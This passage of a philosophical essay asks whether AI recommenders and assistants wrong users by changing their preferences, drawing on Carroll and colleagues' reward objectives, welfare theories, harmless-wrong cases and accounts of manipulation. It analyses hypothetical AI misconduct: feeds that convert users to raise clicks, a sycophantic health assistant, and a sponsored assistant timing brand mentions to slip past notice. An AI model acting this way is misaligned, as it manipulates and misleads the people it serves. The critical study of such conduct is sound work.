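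In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he becomes a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them, even if he later stopped believing. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob. The paper adds that the influence may look good if we change the story but keep the mathematics. If we replace "conspiracy theories" with "opera", for example, many people would be pleased for Bob. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether the system has harmed him.

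The paper compares eight objectives that developers could give a system:

| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the user has at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Can lock them in, or lead her to a life she comes to hate |
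| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can't count improvements on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | Can still reward harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
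| Privileged reward | One set that somebody selects as correct | Requires a moral choice, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to maximising this reward. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy video, because Bob hates it, but gains 100 for each later one, because he has become a believer. From the third video onwards, the system has a higher total from converting him than it would have from leaving him alone.

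Final reward is even more permissive. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for junk food. An assistant that aims at her eventual satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. She would then eat badly and feel fine about it. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to training chatbots on ratings, which can make them sycophantic.

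Initial reward would have protected the feed user if the system had learned her preferences in January, when reading scored 10 and videos scored 2. If the system first learned them in December, it would keep her on videos even if she later began to miss reading. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage whatever unhealthy thoughts its patient approved of when he signed up. The objective can also push people away from their starting preferences. Derek, a character the paper adapts from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates it.

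Under the natural shifts reward, the system is not rewarded for helping a user develop better preferences than she would have had without it. The constrained objective goes further and forbids the system to change her preferences at all, so an assistant following it would have to refuse the runner's request.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, comes closest to the no-harm condition in the consent argument. "UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative does better by one of those functions without doing worse by another. In the invented feed example, if the user would have gone on reading without the feed, the change fails because it scores 2 by her old preferences, while continuing to read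 scores 10.

This may be too strict, since preferences the user might never have can rule out an option. If the runner could conceivably come to despise all exercise, the preferences she would then have could rule out the river runs. The model also has no direct way to express meta-preferences, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, so it could easily leave out her wish to enjoy running.

The examples are small and artificial, and the paper doesn't prove that no better objective exists. But the choice of standard is a problem even though the paper assumes that the system knows exactly what the user's preferences are and how each action would change them. A company therefore can't expect to solve it just by collecting more data. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

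### Pleasure and objective goods

We could avoid changing standards by measuring welfare by something other than preferences. Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. On this view, pleasure in December is good for the same reason as pleasure in January, so the feed user's new taste doesn't change the standard. Pettigrew illustrates unchanging preferences with someone who likes rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety because each gives her the most physical pleasure at that age. If pleasure were all the feed user ever wanted, the company would only have to find out whether she enjoys her evenings more than she would have with articles.

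She may laugh more, or she may keep scrolling long after she has stopped having fun, like the people in Kirk's trial who came to want their chatbot more and like it less. Such people may be getting what they prefer, but a hedonist can still say they are worse off.

Hedonism has trouble with things people want for reasons other than pleasure. In January the feed user might have chosen to read a harrowing essay about a war instead of watching an hour of funny dog videos, and said that the essay made her life better. On the hedonist's view she was wrong, unless the essay led to more pleasure or less suffering later.

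Objective-list theories hold that certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. If the feed user learned a great deal from articles and learns almost nothing from clips, she has lost something, however content she is. But whether the change harmed her overall depends on the details, since some clips explain how to repair a boiler, some long articles are gossip, and she may have grown closer to her sister because they send each other videos. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list and how to weigh knowledge against friendship. People who think adults may run their own lives will be reluctant to let a company or a government make those decisions.

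The sponsor case looks harmless on all three theories. The drinker enjoys her coffee as much as before, she gets the brand she prefers, and lists of human goods don't include brands of coffee. A list might include autonomy or authenticity, and *Recommended Selves* (Brown 2025) argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who we are as well as what we do. But showing that a taste for coffee matters in that way would take a separate argument.

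### A pill that replaces attachments

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that tests all these theories. He loves his spouse, Sam, along with his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would painlessly remove these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would get so much of what he then wanted that his life as a whole would contain more satisfaction.

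If we judge each life by the desires he would have while living it, he should take the pill. Hedonism implies the same if the pill would also give him more pleasure. Many people would still refuse it, and would be horrified to learn that someone had slipped it into their drink. John Rawls objected in 1982 to theories on which people should be ready to give up any loyalty for a more satisfying life. He called those who would do so "bare persons".

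An objective-list theorist can plausibly say that the pill is bad for Arneson because it makes him lose love and achievement, but this may not be the whole explanation. Suppose a different pill made him leave Sam to spend his days happily reading about science and making new friends at a laboratory. That life could rate as highly as his old one on most objective lists, but he would still have lost Sam.

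Another explanation is that new preferences can't make up for the old ones they replace. If Arneson refuses the pill, nobody ever has the desires it would have created, so refusing disappoints no one. If he takes it, he frustrates desires he actually has. Some philosophers similarly hold that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new people who would be happy. On this view, *w* is 1 for the feed user in January, so the change takes her from 10 to 2.

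But this view has awkward consequences. By December her new preferences exist too, and by them she scores reading at 3 and videos at 12. If only existing preferences count, then turning her into a viewer harmed her, and turning her back would harm her again. The view also makes it hard to explain how a pupil who had no wish to love poetry benefits from coming to love it, since his love doesn't count until he has it.

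How well the pill case applies to the feed depends on what reading meant to the feed's user. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes passing wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and broad values such as security. If she thought of herself as a reader and had friends who knew her as one, losing that is a little like what the pill does to Arneson. If she read articles because they happened to be on her phone, she has lost much less, and the old score of 10 was probably too high.

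### Preference satisfaction as a defence of recommenders

A recommender company is likely to defend its product by saying that the product learns what people prefer and gives them more of it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe this as the dominant story in research on recommender systems. They point out that this story is a moral justification, because it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

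A company that uses clicks as evidence of welfare has to show at least that people click on what they prefer and that getting what they prefer is good for them. The first claim fails when the feed user opens a clip out of boredom and regrets it. The second fails, or at least becomes much harder to defend, when the feed has produced the preference. If the feed helped make her like clips, a correct prediction that she would like them doesn't show that they are good for her.

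Khosrowi and Beck leave open whether a justification is possible, and they outline research that might supply one. Their argument removes one reason to believe that recommenders are harmless, since a high click rate no longer counts as evidence of welfare, but it doesn't show that recommenders harm anyone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its social role, rather than to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. We judge human professionals in much the same way. If a librarian tries to turn readers of history into readers of thrillers because thrillers are easier to supply, we can criticise her without working out how satisfied her readers will be in ten years. But these are standards of conduct, and a company that fell short of them might still have harmed nobody.

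### Uncertainty about harm

A defender of the feed can reply that the critic has shown only that the user might be worse off, by a standard she no longer accepts, and not that she has been harmed. The same is true whenever one person influences another. The friend with the jazz records can't prove that his companion is better off loving jazz than she would have been without it, and nobody thinks he should have waited for proof before sharing his records.

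This is a good reply to someone who says that the feed harmed its user. It supports the consent argument less well, because that argument's second premise is that the change harmed no one, and nobody can know that without knowing the change's effects. A factory that has never tested the river can't call its waste harmless just because no one has found dead fish. The company also differs from the friend, who sees his companion every week and would notice if she were miserable. The company never meets the millions of people it affects, but it could learn a good deal by keeping some of them on a different feed for a year.

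Uncertainty is a much smaller problem in the other two cases. The runner's old and new preferences both favour the change, so it is better for her whatever weight we give them, unless she injures herself. The coffee drinker's life as a whole rates about the same whether we judge it by her old preferences or her new ones.

The defender can go further in the feed user's case and say that there is no fact about which life is better. If her old and new standards have no common measure, she is not worse off than she would have been without the feed, so it has not harmed her on the definition of harm used here. Arneson took a similar view of his pill, writing that if a friend swallowed one by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake.

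But by the same reasoning, deliberately crushing the pill into the friend's soup would be harmless. Most people would say that this does him a terrible wrong. If they are right, either he is worse off after all, or the wrong is something other than making him worse off. If he is worse off, lives with different standards can sometimes be compared, and the defender can't assume that the feed user's two lives are beyond comparison. If the wrong is something else, changing someone's preferences may be wrong even though it harms no one.

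## Whether an act can be wrong though harmless and agreed to

Crushing Arneson's pill into a friend's soup seems wrong even if we can't say that his new life is worse than his old one. But the friend never agreed to swallow it, so the case can't refute the consent argument. In most well-known examples of harmless wrongs, the victim didn't consent either.

### Wrongs that leave no trace

A stranger lets himself into your house while you are at work, takes a nap in your bed and leaves. He damages nothing, and nobody ever finds out. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein uses this case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). Most people think that the stranger has wronged you, although he has left you no worse off. Ripstein starts from Mill's remark that each of us is sovereign over his own body and mind, and argues that anyone who takes this seriously has to give up the harm principle. On his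 view, the stranger wrongs you because you are entitled to decide who sleeps in your bed, and he took that decision away from you.

Harm looks even less relevant if the stranger notices a smouldering heater on his way out and unplugs it, saving the house. You are far better off for his visit and might well thank him, but he still had no right to be in your bed.

Gerald Foos, who owned a motel near Denver, reportedly spent decades secretly watching his guests' intimate lives. He told the journalist Gay Talese that this was "harmless" because the guests didn't know. Boonin (2017) uses the case to ask whether an undiscovered peeping Tom harms his victims. Solomon (2010), answering a question about a man who spied on his roommate, says the man may have done wrong by violating her privacy even if he hurt nobody. She also doubts that such spying is harmless in practice, because a secret like that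 tends to damage a friendship.

*Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) argues that covert watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, and that philosophers who say otherwise have failed to show why. The paper acknowledges that the intuition that such watching is wrong is stubborn, and it still favours severe punishment when victims find out, since this can do them grave harm. But if the watching itself wronged nobody, it is hard to explain what a guest who found out would be upset about.

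In *The Wrongness of Rape*, Gardner and Shute (2000) base an argument on this kind of reaction. They imagine a man who rapes an unconscious woman. She has no injuries and never learns what happened, and a bus kills him as he leaves the house, before he has told anyone. They think such a case is unusual but possible, and plainly still a rape and a serious wrong. In more typical cases, much of the harm beyond physical injury comes from how the victim sees what the rapist did to her, which may leave her humiliated, for example, or unable to trust men. These reactions are reasonable only if he had already done something wrong. If they were what made the act wrong, her distress would be irrational. Gardner and Shute conclude that the wrong must exist before the harm. They think it lies in what they call the sheer use of a person, which means treating someone as a thing.

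*Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) objects that their example of a harmless rape depends on an outdated idea of trauma. Trauma may depend not only on how a victim later views what happened but also on her nervous system, which may respond to a threat without deliberation. If this can happen while she is unconscious, the rape in the example may not be harmless. That would weaken the example more than the argument, because there would still need to be a reason for a victim's humiliation and loss of trust.

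The objection also does not affect Gardner and Shute's other example. While you are on holiday, an estate agent who has your keys takes some old clothes from your attic and gives them to a charity shop. You had forgotten about them and never notice they are gone. He has still violated your property rights. Because you had no use for the clothes and no attachment to them, Gardner and Shute explain this wrong differently, by appealing to the value for everyone of a system in which owners decide what happens to their things. If they are right, harmless wrongs can be wrong for different reasons.

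### Calling the intrusion itself a harm

Many people resist the idea of a harmless wrong by saying the intrusion is itself the harm. An essay in The Point describes an interview in which someone asked the journalist Glenn Greenwald for hard evidence that the American government's mass surveillance had harmed individuals. The essayist wanted to blurt out that the spying was the evidence.

Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to a person's interests gives this reply some support. *Harm Principles* notes that a trespass can set back an interest in his sense even if the landowner never notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* also describes Joseph Raz's narrower account, on which to harm someone is to diminish her prospects or possibilities. The nap does not do that, since you can do everything you could have done if the stranger had stayed away.

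Another way to count intrusions as harms is to change what we compare. In an example from *Harm Principles*, a doctor maliciously gives a patient a drug that prolongs her fever, but if he hadn't, another doctor would have poisoned her. If we compare her condition with what would otherwise have happened, he hasn't harmed her, which is odd given his malice. We can avoid that result by comparing her condition with the one she had a right to be in. But if we also hold that any violation of a person's rights makes her worse off, then every such violation, including the nap, is a harm.

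These moves stretch "harm" until it covers almost anything we object to. The legal philosopher Antony Duff makes this complaint about the harm principle in criminal law. If we widen the definition each time we meet an act that the law should obviously punish, the principle comes to mean only that we may punish what we think we may punish. In the consent argument, likewise, "harms no one" would come to mean "violates no one's rights", and premise 1 would mean little more than that an act is permissible if it wrongs nobody.

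A broad definition of harm also makes the argument's two conditions, no harm and consent, overlap. Suppose the nap harms you by setting back your interest in controlling your home. If you had told the stranger to use the bed whenever he liked, you would have been exercising that control, so your consent would remove the harm along with the wrong. For this kind of harm, requiring "no harm" as well as consent would add nothing. It is clearer to define harm in the ordinary way, by comparing how the person's life goes with how it would otherwise have gone, and to accept that some wrongs are harmless.

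### What consent changes

The cases of the nap, the motel and the clothes therefore refute the view that an act is permissible if it harms nobody. A company that defended its product only by saying that users are no worse off would have no answer to these cases. But they do not refute the consent argument, because none of the victims consented.

Most of these acts would not be wrong if the person affected had consented. If you had told a friend that your bed was free on weekdays, there would be nothing wrong with his nap. Contestants on some television programmes agree to let strangers watch them sleep and quarrel for weeks. Gardner and Shute themselves point out that shaking someone's hand, or stripping her wallpaper while she is at work, is wrong without consent and innocent with it. A defender of the consent argument can say that this is why the argument requires consent as well as the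 absence of harm.

Consent may not remove every kind of objection so easily. If the nap is wrong because you have the right to decide who uses your bed, your permission removes the objection, since giving permission is one way of exercising that right. But if an act is wrong because it treats a person as a thing, it is less obvious that the person's agreement makes it acceptable. Philosophers and lawyers have discussed several cases in which people agree to things that still seem wrong to many of us.

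### A contract to become a slave

Mill's slavery contract usually leaves the slave much worse off. To test the consent argument, suppose instead that a man with ruinous debts sells himself to a kind master, who pays the debts and gives him comfortable lodgings and work he enjoys. He lives better than he would have as a free man, unless we count freedom itself as part of living well.

Mill thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, and that neither the law nor public opinion should enforce it. The master would then get no help keeping a slave who wants to leave, but this doesn't show that he wrongs a slave who is happy to stay. Feinberg thought a liberal could refuse to enforce these contracts without rejecting consent. Hardly anyone would sell himself freely and with a clear head, and checking each case would be expensive and unreliable, so the state may presume that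 the seller's choice was involuntary.

A liberal can also say that the wrong happens after the contract is signed. Suppose the slave works willingly at first, but in the third year he asks to leave and the master locks the gate. The master still has his signature, but the slave no longer agrees to be there. We object to holding a man by force, and we can do so while accepting that consent makes harmless acts permissible.

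Even if the slave never asks to leave, the philosopher Philip Pettit would say that he is unfree, because he lives at his master's mercy however kind the master is. That seems to be a reason against the arrangement that doesn't depend on how things turn out. But it may bother us partly because the master could turn cruel next week, which is a worry about the risk of harm. The example gives a strong reason to keep consent revocable, but it is much weaker evidence that someone can be wronged by an arrangement that he agreed to, still agrees to and could leave tomorrow.

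### Gladiators in Yankee Stadium

In 1971 the American writer Irving Kristol remarked that even the most committed libertarians would not permit gladiatorial contests between consenting adults in Yankee Stadium. Feinberg discussed the challenge in *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), the last of his four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law.

People object to such a contest because it is cruel and because a crowd shouldn't enjoy watching a man die. But one of the fighters dies, so the contest is an example of a harmless wrong only under a narrow definition of harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Feinberg counts a setback to someone's interests as harm only when another person's wrongful act or omission causes it, and a gladiator does not wrong an opponent who freely accepted the risk. If harm means being worse off, the dead man was harmed, and the contest can't refute an argument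 that applies only when nobody is worse off.

To get a real test, suppose instead that doctors can restore every fighter to perfect health by morning, and that the crowd still comes to see men die. Many people would still find the show degrading. A liberal would ask whether the spectators go home more callous, which could harm the people they live with, and whether the fighters chose freely or just needed the money. If we stipulate that the spectators become no more callous and the fighters chose freely, some people will still think it bad that the show takes place. On Feinberg's view, though, it is an evil that gives nobody a grievance, because the fighters agreed to take part and no one else has lost anything.

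Feinberg accepted that such evils may exist. He came to think that they could count slightly in favour of a ban, but would hardly ever be enough to justify one. He was arguing against legal moralism, which he defined, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, as the view that the state may legitimately prohibit conduct because it is inherently immoral, even though it causes neither harm nor offence. Someone can reject legal moralism and still think the show immoral. A company that cites Feinberg in defence of premise 1 has therefore misread him, because he was arguing about what legislators may punish and allowed that an act could be wrong without harming anyone.

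A ban on harmless trespass can be justified in much the same way as a speed limit on an empty road. *Harm Principles* argues that if the law banned only harmful trespass, more people would probably enter other people's houses, and some of them would find the owner at home. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the nap. Spena, in *Harmless Rapes?*, calls Gardner and Shute's example a false problem for the harm principle. Victor Tadros argues in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* (2011) that neither harm nor sovereignty supplies a valid principle of criminalisation, though each is partly right. We could settle that dispute without learning whether consent and the absence of harm make an act permissible.

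### The man who wanted to be thrown

In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town near Paris, banned a "dwarf-tossing" show at a local nightclub. Customers threw Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism and wore protective padding, a short distance onto an airbed. He wanted to continue and challenged the ban. In 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against him, holding that public order includes respect for human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which decided in 2002 that the ban did not discriminate against him.

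Wackenheim's case is closer than the gladiators' to a harmless act with consent. He earned a living from the show, and the ban probably left him worse off. He told the committee that there was little work for people like him in France and that dignity consisted in having a job. Critics of the show thought it undignified to use a disabled man as a projectile, even if the club padded him well.

The show may still have harmed people other than Wackenheim. Customers who enjoy throwing a man with dwarfism may be more likely to laugh at others with the condition, and a few might try to pick them up. People with dwarfism who wanted nothing to do with the show would then be harmed by it, and Wackenheim could not consent on their behalf. This would be a good objection to the show, but because it depends on harm, it would not show that a harmless act can be wrong.

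Suppose the club holds the show in private and nobody outside hears of it. The remaining objection is that the customers fail to respect Wackenheim himself. A liberal will reply that Wackenheim is the best judge of what his dignity requires, and that it is also disrespectful to tell a grown man that he has misunderstood his own dignity and must give up his job. The reply is strong, but it shows only that the authorities should have left him alone. A customer might accept it and still feel that he ought not to throw Wackenheim.

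The rulings don't settle whether that customer is right, because neither the French court nor the committee had to decide whether the people who threw Wackenheim morally wronged him. The court decided what a mayor may prohibit, and the committee decided whether France had treated Wackenheim unequally.

### The deferential wife

The philosopher Thomas Hill's "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) describes a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, moves wherever his career takes them and hardly forms any interests of her own. When her wishes conflict with his, she treats hers as less important. She is happy and proud of how well she serves him.

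Hill thinks the wife is servile, by which he means that she does not properly understand or value her own moral rights. He is not objecting that she will be unhappy, or that women shouldn't look after their husbands. His argument is broadly Kantian. Morality gives each person equal standing, so someone who respects morality must respect her own standing as well as other people's. On this view, she has a duty to herself not to be servile, and she breaches it even if everyone in the house is content.

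In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that duties to oneself make no sense. He reasoned that you can let me off a debt of ten pounds I owe you, so I could let myself off a duty I owe myself whenever I liked, and a duty I can cancel at will doesn't bind me. Hill, in reply, doubts that we can waive everything we are owed. He suggests that other people should show a person some minimum of respect, however willing she is to accept humiliation.

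If this is right, there is a duty that consent can't remove, which is what a critic of premise 1 needs. But the example supports this less well than it first appears to. If the wife doesn't understand that she has rights against her husband, she has not validly waived them, and her case resembles that of Enoch's hungry woman. If she does understand them and has thought about her reasons for setting her wishes aside, she is not obviously servile. To refute premise 1, the critic needs a wife who knows that she is her husband's equal, freely agrees to live as if she were not, and is no worse off for it. Such a wife may be possible, but if we find her life troubling, this may be because we doubt that she meets all these conditions.

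Even if she wrongs herself, that alone doesn't show that he wrongs her by accepting what she offers. Hill's minimum of respect could supply the missing reason. A husband who never asked where *she* would like to live, because she never complained, would be failing her in some way.

### Julie, Mark and the psychologists

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people react to acts that seem harmless and consensual. In the best-known story, which Jonathan Haidt published in 2001, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex while on holiday in France. They use two forms of contraception, and both enjoy it. They decide not to do it again, and the secret makes them feel closer. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Alignment*, use the story in their teaching on moral judgement. Unlike the homeowner in Ripstein's case, Julie and Mark both agreed, so anyone who thinks they did wrong has a possible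 example of a wrong that is harmless and agreed to.

Haidt reported that most people immediately condemn Julie and Mark and then search for a reason. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or emotional damage until they remember there was none. Many eventually say they can't explain why it's wrong but just know that it is. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, with reasons added later.

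In "The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition" (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argue that people understand wrongdoing as one person making another suffer, so when an act seems wrong, they assume it has a victim. In five studies, participants tended to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, and thinking about such acts brought harm and suffering to mind. The effect appeared even when participants had to answer quickly, which suggests they were not inventing victims afterwards to justify their judgments.

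Edward Royzman and colleagues re-examined the case of Julie and Mark in 2015. Their participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, and some held that incest breaks a moral rule whatever its effects. After the researchers excluded everyone who had either reason, hardly anyone remained who seemed dumbfounded.

Later work has not settled the matter. Matthew Stanley, Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reported in 2019 that people judged such acts more wrong the more likely they thought the acts were to cause harm. Drawing attention to harms that could have happened but didn't made their judgements harsher. This is sensible, since we blame a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied to Royzman in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that the reason produced the judgement. They checked whether participants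 could state their reasons unprompted or apply them consistently in other situations. Many could not, and dumbfounding reappeared.

These studies affect how much we can trust our reactions. If people who condemn Julie and Mark are picturing a pregnancy or a ruined family, they are judging a different act from the one in the story, so their condemnation is not evidence that a harmless act can be wrong. A philosopher who feels sure that Ripstein's stranger did wrong may likewise be thinking about what would have happened if the owner had come home early. *Harm Principles* makes the related point that the stranger's nap arguably creates a small, unjustified risk of harm.

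But the studies can't rule out harmless wrongs. People may see a victim where there is none, and a judgement can be correct even if the person who makes it gives a poor reason or none. A man who can't say why it was wrong for Foos to watch his guests may still be right that it was. Even if everyone on earth were dumbfounded by Julie and Mark, that wouldn't show that the two did wrong, since whole societies have mistakenly felt certain that harmless things were wrong, including marriages between people of different races.

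The same caution applies to any survey about AI. Suppose a company described the sponsor case to 1,000 people, told them that the new coffee was as good and as cheap as the old one, and found that 800 thought the assistant had done wrong. We wouldn't know how many of the 800 believed what they were told about the coffee. Some might have been thinking of the next sponsor, whose product might be worse.

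### What is left to object to

In the running example, once the user consents, only harm could make the assistant's act wrong. Even before considering her consent, it is hard to find another reason to call it wrong, since the assistant is helping her pursue her own aim, and wanting to enjoy exercise isn't servile.

Suppose the feed user would have carried on after a proper warning, since her consent is valid only if she would have. A critic might say she is wasting a mind that used to enjoy long essays. Kant thought we have a duty to develop our talents, but if she has such a duty, she is the one who breaches it, and the company at most makes this easier. The critic might also regret a world in which fewer people read. If that leaves voters ignorant or puts good magazines out of business, it harms other people. If it has no bad effects on anyone, it is the kind of evil that Feinberg thought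 gives nobody a grievance, and the feed user can't complain of it on her own behalf.

A request far more extreme than those of the three users would be harder to defend. A user might tell her assistant, "Make me want whatever you recommend," and end up healthier and happier than she would have been because it recommends well. Her request combines features of Mill's contract and Hill's marriage, since she stops forming wishes of her own and can no longer use them to judge what the assistant does. If she can never take the request back, we can object as we did to the locked gate. Even if she can, an assistant that showed her Hill's minimum of respect would sometimes ask what she wanted before making a recommendation.

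The coffee drinker, as things stand, belongs with the victims who never agreed. What she agreed to did not cover what the company did, so it can't answer her by pointing out that she lost nothing. Suppose you give a neighbour your key so that she can water the plants, and she charges a friend ten pounds to nap in your bed. Your permission to enter the house didn't cover that. Your bed is yours in a way that a taste for coffee may not be, because friends change each other's tastes all the time without asking. But the coffee drinker let the assistant choose things on the understanding that it was acting for her, and the company sold that access to somebody else. If she finds out and feels used, Gardner and Shute would point out that her annoyance makes sense only if the company had already done something to deserve it, so the annoyance isn't what makes the act wrong.

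Now suppose that the company had explained the sponsorship properly and she had agreed. The objection about her right to decide no longer applies, and neither does the comparison with the neighbour who has the key. Feinberg noted that one person can exploit another without harming her and with her full consent, but this bargain is hard to call unfair, since the coffee is just as good and costs no more. The company does use her to make money, but so does every café she visits. If the company's conduct is still wrong, it must be because of how the assistant creates the taste, for example through mentions of the brand that work only while she isn't thinking about them.

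## Manipulation and loss of autonomy as objections

Suppose the coffee drinker's assistant tells her plainly that a sponsor pays for some suggestions and that users often come to prefer the brands they see. She agrees. Over the next few months, the assistant learns that a brand name affects her most in the fourth step of a recipe, where she hardly notices it, so it puts the sponsor's name there. Her coffee is as good and as cheap as before, and she knew about the sponsor. Many people would still say the assistant manipulates her.

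If they are right, premise 1 may be false, because manipulation can be wrong without doing harm. A man who tricks his sister into seeing a doctor may do her a lot of good, but she can still resent the trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. But manipulation isn't always wrong. A magician misdirects his audience and a poker player bluffs, and neither wrongs anyone, because the audience and the other players agreed to this kind of trickery. Whether consent has the same effect when an AI system changes what someone wants depends on what manipulation is and why it is wrong.

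### Four accounts of manipulation

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Joris Graff explains in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) that the ideals that count are the manipulator's own, so a man who frightens his friends about a danger he believes is real is not manipulating them. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but rejects it.

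The account doesn't fit the coffee case well. Preferring one good coffee to another is not a mistake, so the assistant has not led her desire astray. At most, it has led her attention astray, since a brand no better than its rivals doesn't deserve a mention in every recipe.

Consent can't make a false belief true. If you ask a friend to lie about your exam results until the weekend is over, your belief on Saturday is still false, but your request affects whether he wrongs you. In 2025 Noggle argued that manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, and someone may reasonably accept a small mistake for the sake of a quiet weekend.

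Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this account, disclosure removes part of what makes an influence manipulative. The coffee drinker knows that a sponsor pays for some suggestions. She doesn't know that the fourth step of tonight's curry recipe is one of them, or why the assistant put it there. With a label, she would know which mentions are sponsored but not how the assistant chose their timing. In the autocomplete experiments, people's opinions shifted even after a warning.

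Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects this account because some manipulation is open. In an example from Anne Barnhill, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of his purpose. After a stressful event she gives in. More disclosure would not have helped either woman, because neither man was hiding anything.

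On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses his method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person reasons. Mike may sincerely believe that New York is dangerous, but he makes Janice feel guilty because it is effective, and she learns nothing about the city's crime rate from feeling guilty. Klenk compares manipulators to people who talk without caring whether what they say is true, rather than to liars, who mean to say something false.

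Influence can be careless even when it is disclosed. A company can publish every detail of how its assistant chooses when to mention a brand, and the assistant will still choose the moment that works. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, applies this to people who agree to let researchers manipulate them in an experiment. He thinks the researchers still do them an injustice, though perhaps a trivial one that leaves the experiment permissible on the whole. In his view, the injustice is the carelessness, which breaks a norm about showing reasons to others. But if a volunteer has knowingly released the researchers from that norm, it is hard to see what complaint she still has.

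Jessica Pepp and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as manipulation only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and only if this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. Their example in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a post summarising their view, is the way Instagram's algorithm recommends posts.

Graff illustrates the idea with a fictional woman called Alice. One evening her social media feed shows her photos of friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with staying in. Then it shows her an advert for a ticket seller, and she buys two concert tickets. The feed uses this sequence because people like her tend to click after it, so it manipulates her. In another version, her friend Brandon happens to message her at the same moment and invites her to the concert. Her mood makes her just as ready to accept, but it doesn't explain his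 message, which he would have sent anyway, so he doesn't manipulate her.

Even if Alice consented, the photos would still be there because they make her click. On this account, a user can consent to the influence and still be a target of manipulation, though whether the manipulation wrongs her is a separate question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sophie Gibert thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If she is correct, someone who waives that right removes the wrong, so manipulation provides no separate objection to premise 1.

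### Hypnosis, therapy and steering oneself

A smoker pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her. Philosophers often use hypnosis as an example of influence that bypasses reason, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people almost certainly exaggerate how well it works. Suppose it works perfectly, and she gags when she next lights a cigarette.

On most of the four accounts, the hypnotist has manipulated her. He chose the suggestion because it would work, and it affects her without any reasoning on her part. She knows that he hypnotised her, but she can't observe the suggestion at work. It is less clear whether he has manipulated her on Noggle's account, since disgust at something that may kill her is arguably fitting. Even if he has, he has not wronged her. She had told him her reasons for stopping, and she hired him because knowing them had not been enough, so it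 would be odd to complain that he failed to show her those reasons.

Suppose that a chewing gum company pays the hypnotist to add a craving for its gum. If he does this secretly, he wrongs her, even though the technique is the same. If he offers her the session at half price in return for adding the craving, and she agrees, she may have no complaint. But the craving doesn't help her stop smoking, and she accepts it only to get the discount.

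Much psychotherapy is not manipulation on any of these accounts. A therapist who asks a patient what evidence he has that his colleagues despise him is helping him consider reasons. Other treatments rely less on argument. A man who is terrified of dogs may sit in a room with an old labrador every week until his fear fades. His fear then better matches the danger the dog poses, so on Noggle's account this treatment is the opposite of manipulation.

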